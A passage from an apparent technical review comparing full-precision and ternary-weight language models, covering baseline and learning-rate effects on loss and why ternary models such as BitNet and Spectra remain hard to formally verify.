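| Network | 16 million bytes, full precision | 16 million bytes, ternary | 130 million bytes, full precision | 130 million bytes, ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 wide layer | 2.84 | 3.43 | 2.20 | 2.31 |
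| Transformer, 3 layers | 3.24 | 3.87 | 2.14 | 2.33 |
| Transformer, 6 narrow layers | 3.48 | 4.16 | – | – |
| Atome-LM's design | 2.81 | 3.29 | 1.67 | 1.99 |
| Simple recurrent network | 2.70 | 3.38 | 1.52 | 1.94 |

With 16 million bytes of text, the worst full-precision transformer had a loss 22.6% higher than the best. The ternary version of Atome-LM's design had a loss 16% higher than the best full-precision transformer and 5% lower than the worst. A researcher who compared it with only one of these transformers could therefore conclude either that ternary weights increase the loss or that they do not.

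The best shape also depends on the amount of training. After training on 130 million bytes, the single-layer transformer had the highest loss of the three shapes that Veldanda tested in full precision, and the three-layer one had the lowest. Ternary weights raised the single-layer transformer's loss by only 5.3%, partly because its full-precision version was weak. The best ternary transformer's loss was 7.8% higher than that of the best full-precision one.

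The penalty was much larger for the other designs, at 19.5% for Atome-LM's design and 28.1% for the recurrent network. Veldanda warns against attributing the difference to architecture alone. The transformers kept 11% to 22% of their parameters in full precision, compared with about 2% for the others. The transformers also had a higher loss to begin with, so they may have learned fewer fine details that rounding could remove.

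Changing the learning rate can also reverse a result. Veldanda tested the late switch that Liu and colleagues recommend, training in full precision on the first 90% of the text and in ternary on the last 10%. At a conventional fine-tuning rate, Atome-LM's design ended with a loss 15.3% higher than after ternary training from scratch. At a rate 30 times higher, its loss was 4.7% lower than after training from scratch. Veldanda did not tune the learning rate for training from scratch, so the true advantage of switching late may be smaller.

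These percentages are for tiny networks and very simple text, and may not hold for large models. But choosing a baseline is a problem at every size. Spectra used one shape at each size, and Ma and colleagues compared their models with 16-bit baselines they had trained themselves.

### Why this evidence is indirect

Ternary language models restrict only the weights. BitNet b1.58 keeps 8-bit activations, and Spectra's models keep 16-bit ones. Both use softmax attention, gated activation functions and a form of layer normalisation, all of which are hard for verifiers. BitNet adds to the difficulty by normalising more often. Kaushal and colleagues count four to seven normalisations in each of its layers, compared with two in their own Spectra models.

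The 8-bit activations alone rule out the simple counting method that exact solvers use for binarized networks. A strictly binarized neuron with 3,072 inputs has only 3,073 possible sums. A ternary neuron with as many inputs can have 780,289 if the inputs are whole numbers from −127 to 127, as 8-bit activations allow, and the next layer uses more than the sign of the sum.

The models are also not very sparse. Georganas and colleagues found that between 30% and 51% of the weights were zero. By comparison, training removed at least 85% of the weights in Jia and Rinard's larger CIFAR-10 network, and up to 99.9% of the weights are zero in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers.

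These design choices suit fast, low-memory inference. Ma and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model used 3.55 times less memory than the 16-bit version and ran 2.71 times faster. *Bitnet.cpp* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) made ternary models run up to 6.25 times faster than 16-bit ones on ordinary processors. But the arithmetic often stays the same, because standard chips usually convert ternary weights back to a higher precision before multiplying, as Geens, Heldens and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardware Generation and Exploration of Lookup Table-Based Accelerators for 1.58-bit LLM Inference*.

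The gaps in Spectra and ParetoQ therefore measure the accuracy lost from only one of the changes needed for verifiability, restricting the weights. That loss is at most about 6 points on common-sense tasks. The gaps do not include any loss from using binary activations or from replacing softmax, gates and normalisation, and none of these studies tests those changes together with ternary weights.

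None of these works reports a formal proof about a one-bit or ternary language model. BEAVER could check such a model one prompt at a time, but it works from output probabilities, so ternary weights would not make its proofs easier.
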